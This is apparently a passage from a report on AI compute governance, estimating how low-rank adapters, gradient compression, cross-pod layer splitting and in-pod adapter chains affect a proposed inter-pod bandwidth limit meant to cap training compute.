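Low-rank training narrows this margin. A rank-128 adapter for a matrix 16,384 wide, as in the largest Llama 3.1, has 1/64 as many numbers as the matrix, so a pod that sent adapters would send 1/64 as much data before compression. If a developer could compress adapters as much as full gradients, which nobody has shown, the 100-fold slowdown for outgoing data would shrink to less than twofold. Incoming data would shrink less, as in LoRA-the-Explorer, so a strict limit on incoming traffic would still restrict this kind of training.

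Other low-rank methods reduce traffic in both directions. *From O(mn) to O(r²)* (2026) compresses gradients from both sides, so the traffic for each weight matrix depends on the rank, not the size of the matrix. Developers can also place different layers in different pods, which exchange intermediate results for each token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that their limit would make this about 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training, even with 100-fold compression. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) also compressed these intermediate results with a low-rank projection, with a modest loss of performance in models of up to 1 billion weights. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such advances will close the gap completely, but they expect that authorities will have to adjust the limits over time.

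A bandwidth limit would not stop a developer from training a chain of adapters inside a single pod, because the stages run one after another and the weights never have to leave, though it would limit the chain to the speed of that pod. At 40% of peak, 128 H100s take about 229 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about two years and nine months to finish all 750 stages. A developer in a hurry would probably not wait for the full chain but might well wait 229 days, so enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would still depend on counting the compute used inside each pod.
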